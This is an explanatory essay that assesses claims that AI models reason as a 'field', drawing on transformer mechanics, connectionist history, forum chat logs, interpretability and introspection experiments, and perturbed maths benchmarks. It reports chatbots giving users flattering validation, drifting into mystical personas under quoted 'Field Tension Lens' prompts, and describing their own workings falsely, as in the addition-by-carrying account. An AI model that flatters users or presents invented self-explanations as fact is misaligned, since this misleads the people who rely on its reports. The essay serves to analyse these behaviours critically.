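# Claims that AI systems reason without stored templates or logic chains, and how to test them

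## What is claimed, and how a transformer produces an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a passage, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind, and nearly all such models use a design from 2017 called the transformer. Developers set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers and train it on an enormous body of text, which changes those numbers. The resulting numbers, rather than rules written by a person, determine how the model answers a question. This leaves plenty of room for disagreement about how the model arrives at its answers.

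One view holds that an AI system reasons without stored templates or chains of logic, by adapting as a "field" to whatever it receives. Users, self-published authors and developers have put forward versions of this view. It has no standard definition or single known source, and the wording varies widely. *I Am No Longer GPT*, a post by KiyoshiSasano on the forum LessWrong, attributes a change in GPT-4's answers to "field-driven structural collapse". Another post there, *Structural Resonance Emitter*, describes GPT-4 as restructuring itself in response to a user's narrative. These versions are better treated as a family of claims than as one thesis.

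Claims of this kind have three parts: the model does not retrieve a ready-made answer or form of answer, it does not work through steps, and its whole state shifts to suit the input and produces the answer. One part can be true while another is false, and each can be true of a model in one sense and false of the same model in another.

### No stored templates

Most people probably take "stored template" to mean a passage of training text that the model stores and reproduces. On that reading, the claim that a model uses no stored templates looks plausible for a question like "All dreps are green. Milo is a drep. What colour is Milo?" The word "drep" is invented, so a correct answer is unlikely to be copied from a sentence about dreps. The claim could still be wrong when someone asks the same model for the opening line of a famous novel.

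A template can also be a pattern with slots. The pattern here would be "All X are Y. Z is an X. What colour is Z?", with "Y" as the answer. Logic exercises of this form are common. A system that had only the pattern would answer correctly for dreps and any other nonsense word, and to a user this would look like fresh reasoning. It would fail if someone reworded the problem so that it no longer fitted the pattern, for instance by writing that nothing is a drep unless it is green.

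In the widest sense, a template includes any procedure that is stored and reused. Someone who knows long division has stored a method without storing the individual sums. A model might likewise store, in its weights (the numbers fixed by training), a general way of applying a property of a class to its members, however the question is worded. Denying that a model has templates in this sense is a much stronger claim than denying that it has memorised sentences, because whatever a model can do with a new input has to come from something it acquired in training. It is an open question whether that is one general procedure, many special cases, or some of each.

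### No logic chains

A logic chain is a series of intermediate results that leads to an answer. Some chains are visible because many models write out reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. In the example, the text might read "Milo is a drep, all dreps are green, so Milo is green." It is easy to check whether a model writes such text, unless the company that runs the model hides it, but much harder to establish whether the answer depends on the text.

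A model can also reply "Green" straight away, without writing any steps. Intermediate results may or may not have occurred in its activations, the numbers it computes afresh for each input. Suppose the question continues, "What should a driver do at a traffic light of Milo's colour?" If the model replies "Go", it may have reasoned silently, passing through an internal state that stood for green although the word never appeared in the reply. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) names one version of this, in which a model carries out the subtasks of a composite task at different depths of the network. Alternatively, the model may have reached the same reply through some association between the wording and "Go", without ever representing Milo's colour.

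A formal rule applies to statements because of their form. For example, one rule infers "c is B" from "all A are B" and "c is an A", whatever A, B and c are. A system could pass through a series of intermediate results without any such rule, if each result merely tended to cause the next. It could also apply a rule in a single operation, with no intermediate result. So "no logic" and "no steps" are different claims, and evidence against one may not be evidence against the other.

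### Adaptation as a field

In physics, a field assigns a value to every point in a region, as a weather map does with temperature. In claims about AI, "field" usually means a continuous state of the whole system that shapes the answer. The most modest precise reading is that the field is the model's activations, which are vectors, or long lists of numbers. Vectors can change by small amounts in any direction, and a small change in wording can shift them slightly. "The model adapts as a field" then means that the input sets the activations and the activations determine the reply.

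A stronger reading borrows from dynamical systems theory, which studies how states change over time. An attractor is a state that such a system moves towards from nearby states, as a marble released near the bottom of a bowl rolls to the lowest point. If a model reasons by settling into attractors, then slightly different starting states should end up in the same place, and a small disturbance on the way should die out. Anyone who makes these predictions also has to specify what counts as time, which could be the passage of activations from layer to layer, the sequence of words in a reply, or the turns of a long conversation. A model might have attractors in one of these senses but not in the others.

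"Field" can also be a metaphor for responsiveness. A user notices that tone, subject and earlier remarks all affect the reply at once, and "field" is a fair word for that experience, but the metaphor doesn't specify anything to measure.

Some writers reject that reading of their work. *From Context to Field*, a self-published paper on the design of AI agents, presents the history of field concepts in science as evidence for a field view, not as ornament. Its "Field" is a structured medium that includes relevance, invariants, transform rules and the coupling between a system and its environment, which makes it much broader than a model's internal state. Because this Field includes rules, a theory of fields need not be a theory of reasoning without rules.

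These claims are hard to pin down partly because they mix levels of description. In the preprint *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly makes this complaint about a rival slogan, that language models merely match patterns. He uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the representations and procedures it uses to solve it, and the physical machinery. Kelly argues that "pattern matching" describes the training task reasonably well but explains almost nothing about the procedure, much as "gravity acting on water" is true of a river but does not explain the shape of its drainage system. The same caution applies to "field". That a model consists of continuous numbers is a fact about its machinery, and it does not establish whether the model's procedure uses templates or chains.

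### One question through a transformer

The drep question enters a transformer as tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model takes in and puts out. A common word is usually one token, while an invented word such as "dreps" probably breaks into two or three. Every token in the vocabulary has a number, and a table in the model's weights maps each number to a vector, called the token's embedding. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the starting vector at each position as a combination of the token's embedding and a code for its place in the sequence. (Many recent models add the place later, inside attention.) Without any information about order, "Milo is a drep" and "a drep is Milo" would start out as the same collection of vectors.

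From there on, each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer of the network adds its output. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update for one position as

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$, $h_{\ell}$ is the vector that leaves it, and the two $\Delta$ terms are what the layer's attention and feed-forward parts add. The feed-forward part works on the vector after attention has changed it. The name "residual stream" comes from the plus signs, because a layer adds to its input and does not replace it, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains. *A Geometric Perspective* concludes that information is preserved and refined with depth. This is true by default, but a later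 layer can add a vector that cancels an earlier contribution.

Attention is the part that moves information between positions. When the model is about to answer, the vector at the last position has to pick up something from "green", which stands near the beginning of the text. A layer does this with several attention heads side by side, and each head computes

$$\operatorname{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

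Each head has its own learned matrices, which *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists as the query, key and value projections. They turn the vector at every position into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables with one row for each position, which hold the queries, keys and values. $K^{\top}$ is $K$ with rows and columns swapped, so the product $QK^{\top}$ contains one score for every pair of positions, and the score is high when the query at one position lines up with the key at the other. The number $d_k$ is the length of a key vector; dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing just because the vectors are long. Softmax then turns each row of scores $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ into positive shares that add up to one:

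$$\operatorname{softmax}(s)_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Multiplying by $V$ gives a blend of the value vectors in those proportions. In a model that generates text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, because the model sets the proportions for later ones to zero.

Some invented numbers make this less abstract. Suppose that for one head, at the last position, the scaled scores are 3 for "green", 1 for "drep" and 0 for "Milo", and that the other tokens are negligible. Softmax gives shares of about 84%, 11% and 4%, so what the head adds comes mostly from the value vector at "green". If the text had contained "purple" in the same place, the same matrices would have fetched information about purple. Real models have many heads in each of many layers, and the route is often indirect: one head might first carry "green" to the token "dreps", and a head in a later layer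 might carry it on from there. (The attention formula also describes a kind of associative memory, which matters for claims about attractors.)

The feed-forward part, by contrast, works on one position at a time. These layers hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, and the attention matrices hold the other third. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of the errors that models make with brackets, splits their computation into a sum:

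$$\text{FF}(r) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(r \cdot k_i)$$

The vector $r$ is the current state at the position. Each $k_i$ is a fixed vector that acts as a detector (unrelated to the keys in attention), and each $v_i$ is a fixed vector that the layer can add to the stream. The function $\sigma$ roughly keeps strong matches and suppresses weak ones. So $m_i$ measures how strongly the state matches detector $i$, and the layer's output is a mixture of the fixed vectors $v_i$ in proportions that depend on the input.

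A transformer applies its layers in a fixed order, and a large model has dozens of them. *The Transformer Cookbook* likens this to a straight-line program, in which each layer sets some components of the vector and every later layer can use them. In that sense a transformer always computes in sequence. But a layer is a step in a logic chain only if some intermediate state represents an intermediate result, such as "Milo is green", and the final answer depends on it. The transformer's equations neither guarantee nor rule out such a state.

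After the last layer $L$, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective*,

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U \operatorname{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

The left side is the probability of each possible next token $x_{t+1}$, given the text so far, $x_{\le t}$. $\operatorname{LN}$ is layer normalisation, which brings the vector to a standard scale, and $W_U$ is a learned matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. If "green" had a logit of 6, "blue" 3 and "Milo" 1, and all other logits were far lower, softmax would give these three tokens probabilities of about 95%, 5% and under 1%.

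The model's calculation ends with this list of probabilities. Ordinary software then chooses a token, either by always taking the most probable one or by sampling, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities in the example become 77%, 17% and 6%, so sampling picks unlikely words more often. Chance alone may therefore give two people different replies to the same question from the same model, and it may also explain a sudden change of manner in a transcript. The software appends the chosen token to the text, and the model runs again to produce the next one. Each run has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can happen before a token appears. However, later runs take the written tokens as input, so those tokens can carry results forward.

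### Fixed weights and changing activations

That calculation did not change any weights. In a deployed model, the embedding table, the attention matrices and the vectors $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the same before and after the reply, and the same for every user. The activations (the running vectors, the attention shares and the coefficients $m_i$) change with the input.

This is how a model can use new information from a prompt without retaining it. If a user writes that all dreps are green, attention can draw on that sentence for as long as it stays in the text. If the user then adds that dreps turn purple in winter, the model's answers can change accordingly. Researchers call this in-context learning, though it makes no lasting change to the model, and the information about dreps is absent from a new conversation. Products that seem to remember a user across conversations usually save notes as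 text and insert them into later prompts, which leaves the weights unchanged. Separately, a company may later use old conversations to train a new version, which does change the weights.

We can write the model as a function $f_\theta(c, q)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $c$ for the conversation so far and $q$ for the new question. For a fixed $c$, this is a function of the question alone, $g_c(q) = f_\theta(c, q)$, and a different conversation gives a different $g_c$. After two hours of philosophical dialogue, the system therefore answers differently than it did at the start, and people who report that it has "shifted" may well be describing this accurately. The conversation has changed $c$ and the activations that follow from it, but not the architecture or $\theta$.

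The feed-forward sum also makes it harder to treat "stored" and "adaptive" as opposites, because the vectors $v_i$ are stored but their mixture is new each time and may be one that no training example ever produced. A reader could focus on the vectors and speak of templates, or focus on the coefficients of the same equation and speak of a field. Which description is more useful depends on what the vectors do in practice, such as whether a few of them carry a whole memorised phrase or thousands combine to do something general.

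### The dispute before language models

The idea that a system could think without explicit rules was already a serious position in the 1980s, when connectionists modelled the mind with networks of simple units and weighted connections, the ancestors of today's language models. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), defended the older "Classical" view that thought operates on structured symbols. They compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". One writes expressions on a tape, and whenever something of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The other has a node labelled "A and B" connected to a node labelled "A", and the labels are only for human readers. They argued that nothing in the second design prevents a network from inferring P from "P and Q and R" yet failing to infer it from "P and Q". Such a network would be like a person who had learned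 English from a phrase book and could say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Human abilities do not have such gaps, so they concluded that minds need symbols with parts and that networks could at most be the hardware. Chater and Oaksford, in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990), replied that connectionists had already made numerous attempts to build structured representations into networks. This weakens the objection but does not settle it, because, as *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) describes the original dilemma, a network with structured representations risks being a mere implementation of the Classical theory. For Fodor and Pylyshyn, a Classical machine must operate on structured symbols but does not need explicit rules, since its entire program can be in its wiring. Nor did they think that activity throughout the whole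 system set networks apart, since ordinary computers of the day had that too.

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, worked out the opposing position, and parts of it read like a careful version of the field claim. He granted that people sometimes follow rules step by step, as a novice does with a physics textbook, but he rejected the assumption that expert intuition and fluent speech are the same rule-following done unconsciously. In his account, the state of the "intuitive processor" is a vector with one number for each unit. The vector changes according to a differential equation, and the knowledge is in the connection strengths. A concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. He held that descriptions in terms of concepts and rules can still be useful but are incomplete, informal or approximate, and that only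 the level below the concepts allows an exact account. This is a claim about people, and Smolensky called it a hunch whose substantial empirical assessment was probably at least a decade away. A transformer fits part of the account, since it has a state vector and its knowledge is in the weights, but it applies a fixed stack of layers once for each token instead of following a differential equation.

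A decade later, van Gelder (1998) argued in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, against the dominant view that they are digital computers. His favourite illustration was the governor of a steam engine, a spinning device that closes the valve as the engine speeds up and opens it as the engine slows. The engine and governor continuously influence each other, which keeps the speed steady without a separate step to measure it and calculate a correction. Van Gelder left the question of how far minds resemble this to empirical research. Mitchell replied in *Theories of structure versus theories of change* that a full account of cognition would need both computational and dynamical notions, and that the hard part was to understand how structures that process information can emerge within a complex dynamical system. If she is right, a single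 run of a model can involve both a continuous state and a chain of internal results, and finding one does not rule out the other.

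## Chat transcripts and models' accounts of themselves

Smolensky and van Gelder argued from theory, but people who describe today's language models as fields more often start from a conversation. They type something unusual, and the model responds in a strange new style with an account of what has supposedly changed inside it. They tend to rely mainly on that account as evidence.

### Five conversations

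The phrase "Structural Resonance Emitter" comes from a GPT-4 conversation in which the user asked no clear question and offered only a narrative, "an open thought". GPT-4 replied that the narrative caused "a reconfiguration of the generative architecture" and that the user was no longer giving prompts. The user concluded that the model had stopped evaluating the input, begun to read it "structurally", and re-entered its own architecture. If "architecture" means the arrangement of layers, it can't have been reconfigured, because no conversation changes it. The replies plausibly did change in character, though, and the user published a log so that others could examine it.

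Another LessWrong user's "driftfield ecology" has the merit of including a procedure that others can try. The user asks a model "What is a cat?" and follows up with a prompt that begins "Slow down. Breathe serious recursion into this moment" and continues with talk of silence, pressure and breath. GPT-4 first defined a cat, dictionary-style, as a small carnivorous mammal. After the second prompt, it wrote that a cat is "a question that never needs answering" and a creature of thresholds, between wild and tame and between waking and dreaming. Gemini responded similarly. The user inferred that slow, metaphor-heavy prompting goes beyond changing the style and creates a semi-stable symbolic space rooted in the models' internal dynamics. The user also calls the work early fieldwork and says that it is not evidence of sentience.

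In the third case, *An example of using Strong Attractors to boost LLM analogical thinking*, a post on the forum of Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models), gives the full text of a very short prompt. It opens with "Enter 'Field Tension Lens'. Assume Contemplatio: become the empty vessel" and instructs the model to perceive "all semantic vectors and attractors" beneath the surface meaning. The poster then asked whether the model could feel a similarity between the strong nuclear force and a company's balance sheet, profit and loss account and cash flow. According to the poster, models normally answer that these are basically unrelated, but with the prompt Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 and Qwen3 all changed their answer and reported deep common structure. Comparing answers with and without the prompt is sensible, but it's hard to see what would count as a wrong answer. Almost any two things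 have something in common if described abstractly enough, and the prompt instructs the model to look for it.

*Does this dialogue show that transformer-based LLMs already implement dormant...* (Yeung, 2025) contains a much longer chat with Claude Sonnet 4.5 that includes the same prompt. The user first attached a book with a theory of "semantic collapse" in AI systems and asked whether it would become a classic, then typed the lens prompt several long replies later. Claude answered that it had done "something structural, not just stylistic". It described moving from "response-optimization mode" to "field-sensing mode", in which it noticed an attractor pulling it towards an impressive long response. The person who shared the chat on the Hugging Face forum, under the title *Evidence of latent collapse geometry in frontier LLMs?*, inferred that transformers may already contain dormant structures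 for observing themselves, and that language alone can switch them on.

The last case is *LLM "curving" via prompting*, a post on the same forum. The poster wants a model to run in a "field condition" instead of token by token. The prompt defines "self-organization" as a process in which "non-linear curvature collapses" under the system's own weight dynamics. It contrasts this with a process that responds to outside pushes, and sets up a "gravity well" for each. The poster then asks for a two-verse poem about the difference, with pictures. They tried this on more than ten models and believe it moves them away from next-token prediction towards a more holistic use of their weights. But a standard language model still generates the poem one token at a time.

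The poster rightly asks whether the prompt does anything inside the model or is "just prompting for stylistic variation dressed in physics metaphor". Some of the plots in the post appear to come from the activations of an open model, which is better evidence than a poem. However, any change of prompt changes the activations, so the plots would show an effect of the field theory only if they differed from plots for an equally florid prompt without it.

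LessWrong's moderators labelled the first two posts difficult to evaluate, with "potential yellow flags". They explained more fully why they rejected a case study by Riddick (2025), a retired audit manager who had worked with ChatGPT for more than 500 days on a probate case. The site does not accept basic case studies of language models. The moderators add that the content is almost always very similar and that users usually overestimate how novel their case is. They write that most such situations look like "Parasitic AI", the forum's term for chatbot personas that draw people into spreading their output.

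None of this refutes any particular post. The similarity of the replies even supports the posters' belief that the effect is repeatable. But if many people independently get nearly the same mystical replies, something common to the models is probably responsible, which makes it less likely that each person has discovered a special method.

### Words that the prompt supplies

When a user types "field", "attractor" and "collapse", those words become part of the text that the model continues. They probably appear near "tension", "phase" and "resonance" in the model's training text, so a reply in that vocabulary becomes more likely. The reply's own words then make more of the same vocabulary likely. A respondent to *Evidence of latent collapse geometry in frontier LLMs?* explains the chat by saying, roughly, that the user supplied a genre, a stance and a vocabulary, and that the result reads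 like "an internal camera turning inward" because the model applied them to itself.

If someone asked a model to enter an invented "weaving mode" instead, it might describe warp threads pulling tight beneath the words. That description wouldn't be evidence that transformers contain thread. The field version sounds more credible because real papers about neural networks use words like "attractor" and "manifold", but both replies have the same source.

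The Claude chat shows the confound. Claude had the book in its input from the first question, and before the lens prompt appeared it was already using the book's terms, such as "trace torsion", and remarking that it was doing so. Earlier in the chat, it had also said that the theory describes what language models do "phenomenologically, but not how they work mechanically", but after the lens prompt it matched attention, layers and softmax to parts of the theory as if the mechanism were settled. Someone who treats these replies as evidence cannot tell from the transcript which one to believe.

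The person who shared the chat conceded to critics that some flattery was to be expected, but cited the length of one response as stronger evidence. In the original Chinese conversation, Claude had written over 3,000 tokens in a single response, against a usual 200 to 800, which the person said suggested "something like a phase change". Length is measurable, but in the English chat the user remarks on the exceptional length *before* typing the lens prompt, so the prompt can't have caused it there. The attached books and a run of questions about their importance might well have.

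Fairly simple tests can help show whether a model is responding to a prompt's vocabulary or to something deeper. The same respondent suggested one control prompt with a similar atmosphere but no talk of attractors, and another that asks for self-monitoring in plain words. For the curving prompt, another respondent proposed shuffling the labels. If a model describes whichever process is called "self-organization" as deep and inward, even after the definitions are swapped, then its description depends on the name rather than the definition.

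A model can introduce these words without the user supplying them, as seems to have happened with "Structural Resonance Emitter" in the first GPT-4 case. Training text contains a lot of science fiction, spiritual writing and speculation about machine minds, and a slight cue can lead a model to write in the same style. In the curving thread, another user quotes a poem that GPT-4o wrote in "Field Tension Lens" mode. It includes the line "Attention ceased to be a matrix, becoming instead a thread of breath", which the program computed by multiplying matrices.

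Asking more chatbots does not help much either. At the end of Riddick's case, ChatGPT told him that he had seen "a genuine, emergent capability". He gave documentation of its behaviour to seven other AI systems, invited them to find ordinary explanations, and reports that all seven called the behaviour emergent. He argues that their agreement is meaningful because competing companies have no incentive to praise each other's products. But a company's commercial interests don't determine how its chatbot responds to the documentation, which included ChatGPT's own declaration. None of the seven had access to ChatGPT's activations, so their agreement is evidence of how chatbots respond to such material, not of what happened inside ChatGPT.

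### An addition and its explanation

A model's account of itself could still be correct, whatever prompted it. We can check by comparing the account with the model's internals, and simple arithmetic is a good place to start because we know the correct answers.

Researchers with access to the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, traced how it adds 36 and 59. They broke its activations into "features", patterns that recur across many inputs and often have a recognisable meaning, and worked out which features influenced which others. To see which sums activate each feature, they had the model add all 10,000 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99.

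They found two parallel paths. In the approximate one, features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which promotes a sum near 92. The other path computes the last digit exactly, using a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" that promotes a sum ending in 5. The model combines the two and answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

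The researchers then asked the model in a chat for 36 + 59, told it to answer in one word, and got 95. When they asked how it had arrived at this, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers traced this answer too and found the same features as before, with no sign of the carrying that the model described.

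Their explanation is that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. The training text contains many explanations of sums by carrying, so a model that imitates them will also describe carrying. The procedure it uses to get the answer is whatever training built into the weights because it helped predict the right number. The two need not match, and the model isn't necessarily lying when they differ, since it may have no access to the procedure it used.

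This example complicates both a simple field claim and its simple denial. The model did not run through the steps it listed, which supports doubts that a written chain of logic reveals the real computation. But in the same two-digit sum, it did use a "template" in the sense of a stored, reusable procedure, because the last-digit feature works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. It also followed a silent logic chain, passing through intermediate results such as "ends in 5" without writing them.

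The model reuses the stored entry in other contexts. The same "6 plus 9" feature became active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number would probably end in 5. It also became active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where the model could work out the year 1995 from volume 36 because volume numbers count up from 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as the table entry would imply. A reader who sees only the citation has no reason to suspect that the model did any addition.

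This result covers one exchange about one sum with one fairly old model, and the tracing technique captures only part of the computation. Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers on a generalised helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices with what they call the "Clock" algorithm. As the name suggests, rotation alone can produce the last digit of a sum. On a dial with ten marks, for example, a turn of 6 places from 0 followed by a turn of 9 ends at 5, the last digit of 15. This continuous, geometric method suits the word "field" better than a table does, but it is still a definite procedure, and nobody could have discovered it by reading a chat transcript.

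### Planting a concept and asking about it

The addition case shows that a model's report about its own workings can be wrong. Even a true report can be worthless as evidence. For example, a model may correctly reply that it is a transformer simply because its developers trained it to. We therefore need to know whether the report would have been different if the internal state had been different.

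Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing the internal state directly. The work first came out in October 2025, along with a summary for general readers, Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025). Lindsey took 50 random words and recorded a model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about" each word. Subtracting the average activations for other words leaves a vector that stands roughly for the concept, which he then added to the residual stream during an unrelated conversation:

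$$v_w = h(w) - \bar{h}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, v_w$$

Here $h(w)$ is the activation vector for the word $w$, $\bar{h}$ is the average for the other words, and $v_w$ is the concept vector. The vector $h$ is the model's state in the new conversation, $h'$ is its state after the injection, and $\alpha$ sets the injection's strength.

The prompt told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and then named it correctly. The order matters because a model that has already written "ocean" twice could infer from its own text that something has made it talk about oceans, as could anyone reading the transcript.

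Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard versions of the models never claimed to detect one. To check whether the injections merely made the models more inclined to answer yes, Lindsey also tried them with unrelated questions to which the answer is normally no, and found no increase in yes answers. The 20% rate is impressive in one way, because guessing would rarely produce both the detection and the right word, but the method still failed in about four trials out of five, under conditions chosen to suit it.

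The less leading version of the experiment is closer to what forum users do. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without telling it about injections. The model answered yes in 20% of trials without an injection and in 42% of 50 trials with one. Only 2 of those 50 replies suggested real awareness of the injected concept. So when a chatbot says yes to a user who asks whether it feels different, its answer is weak evidence that anything unusual has happened and very weak evidence about what happened.

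In another experiment, Lindsey inserted a word such as "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into the activations before the inserted reply, the model often accepted the word as intentional and made up a story about why bread had come to mind. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state, as a real self-report should, but its explanation was false.

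Attempts to repeat the work have supported detection more clearly than identification. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues including Lindsey, reports moderate detection rates and no false positives across a range of prompts. The effect is strongest when the model is in the assistant role it learns after its main training. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) replicated the experiment in large open models. These models could detect that something was off but couldn't reliably identify it, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Correct identification also took more tokens than detection.

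If Lederman and Mahowald are right about this, and it applies to prompts as well as injections, it undercuts the most important part of the forum transcripts. A model might register that an input is odd, and its reply might reflect that, but the particular description it offers, such as a gravity well or a structural influence vector, would be the part to trust least. Lindsey also thinks the simplest explanation of his results is a collection of separate circuits, each good for one narrow kind of report, and he found no evidence that the model has a general overview of its own "thoughts". A model would need some such overview to observe its whole state as a field and describe it. Future models may well do better, and injection is artificial and might understate what models can do in ordinary use, but the burden is on whoever cites a self-report to show that it is grounded.

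### Drift away from the assistant

Although the models' descriptions are unreliable, their internal states may still change during these conversations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default persona of language models, the helpful assistant, to a single direction in activation space. A model's position along this direction indicates how assistant-like its current state is. The paper calls this position "somewhat fragile". People can deliberately prompt a model away from the assistant end, and it can also drift away unprompted in certain kinds of natural conversation.

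Such drift seems likely during hours of talk about a model's hidden nature, and the lens prompt, with its "empty vessel", reads almost like an instruction to leave the assistant behind. This may explain a good part of the mystical language, because a model that has moved away from the plain-spoken assistant persona has to write in some other voice. But drift alone wouldn't explain why that voice is mystical. That has to come from the training text and the prompt, and a request to breathe recursion into the moment is a strong hint. None of the posters measured the model's position on this axis, so for their conversations the explanation remains a plausible guess.

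If it holds, the posters are partly right. The user's words would have caused a real shift in the model's internal state, spread over a whole reply, which is a field effect on the most modest reading of "field". But this would not mean that the model had stopped using templates. According to *The Assistant Axis*, the direction appears to encode properties of the assistant and of the character archetypes that it draws on. A drift along it would move the model from one learned character towards others, and a learned character is itself a kind of template, a stored pattern that the model reuses.

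### What a transcript can establish

A complete log shows what a particular model wrote on one occasion. Other people can test whether the special prompt reliably changes the model's behaviour, and perhaps how long the change lasts, by repeating the conversation many times from a fresh start, with and without the prompt. The driftfield recipe would probably pass such a test, at least for style.

More transcripts would not reveal the mechanism, because very different mechanisms can produce the same text. A program that carries digits, a model that combines a rough estimate with a table of last digits, and a model that rotates helices would all answer "95". Asking the model which method it used only produces more text, and in the one case above where researchers compared the model's account with its internals, the account was wrong.

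Some people who make these claims have accepted this. In the curving thread, a respondent ranked kinds of evidence, from changes in output up to causal tests on activations. Another participant, who had been developing his own theory, replied that he had removed the claims about mechanism from his manuscript and now presented it as an account of behaviour, with experiments that could prove it wrong.

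## Performance on altered and unfamiliar problems

If a model relies on a stored problem pattern, it should sometimes still give the old answer when we change a detail that alters the correct one. Anyone who can chat with the model can look for this mistake without seeing its activations.

### One problem in three versions

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a schoolbook problem in which two cars set out at the same time from cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other, one at 60 km/h and the other at 70 km/h. The task is to find how many hours they take to meet. The gap closes at 130 km/h, so the answer is 300/130, or about 2.3 hours.

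If the cities are 390 km apart instead, the method stays the same and the answer becomes 3 hours. Yan and colleagues made a different change. They kept the 300 km but had the cars drive away from each other, so that they never meet. What a model answers to the three versions depends on what it has stored:

| What the model has stored | Towards each other, 300 km | Towards each other, 390 km | Away from each other, 300 km |
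|---|---|---|---|
| The text of the problem, with its answer | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
| A pattern with slots (distance divided by the sum of the speeds) | 2.3 hours | 3 hours | 2.3 hours |
| A general procedure for working out how the gap changes | 2.3 hours | 3 hours | Never |

A real model can also give a wrong answer for other reasons. It might make an arithmetic error, or treat the odd condition as a typo and answer a corrected version of the question. It therefore matters which wrong answer the model gives. If the cars are driving apart, "2.3 hours" suggests that the model followed the old pattern, whereas "5 hours" could have almost any cause.

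### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), a team mostly at Apple, tested whether 25 models could still solve maths problems when the details changed but the method stayed the same. For *GSM-Symbolic*, they took 100 questions from GSM8K, a public collection of primary-school maths problems, and generated 50 versions of each by varying the names and numbers. Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, scored 87% on the original questions but averaged 79% on the new versions. GPT-4o fell only from 95% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers generally lowered scores more than changing the names. The team suspected that some of the original questions had leaked into the models' training data, and hypothesised that models try to replicate reasoning steps from that data instead of reasoning logically.

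The evidence for this is weaker than it first looks. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their declines are not statistically significant under one group of critics' assumptions. They also emphasize the spread in scores between sets of 100 questions, which for Gemma2-9B was more than 12 points from worst to best. If a model got a random 21% of questions wrong, its scores on such sets would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.79 \times 0.21 / 100}$, or about 4 points, and the reported figure is 3. Random errors would therefore explain the spread about as well as stored patterns would.

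In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found a clearer sign of memorised solutions. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a public collection of competition problems split into training and test parts, and wrote two variations of each: a "simple" one that the original method still solves and a "hard" one that it does not. MetaMath-13B, an older maths model, solved 32% of the originals from the training part but only 7% of their simple variations. On problems from the test part, it solved 5% of the originals and 8% of the simple variations. It therefore did much better on the exact problems it could have trained on, but lost that advantage when the details changed. OpenAI's stronger o1-mini showed no such pattern. It solved 94% of the originals and 93% of the simple variations from the training part, and 95% and 97% from the test part.

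This failure seems to have largely disappeared from leading models by 2025. That spring, Yan and colleagues excluded from their own benchmark any variations that changed only the numbers, because models handled them too well.

### New conditions

Models had much more trouble when the structure of a problem changed. RoR-Bench, built by Yan and colleagues, has 158 pairs of Chinese text problems, mostly at primary-school level. The second problem in each pair looks almost the same as the first but needs a completely different solution, as with the cars that drive apart. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes long chains of thought, scored 86% on the originals and 23% on the altered problems. OpenAI's o1 scored 86% and 30%.

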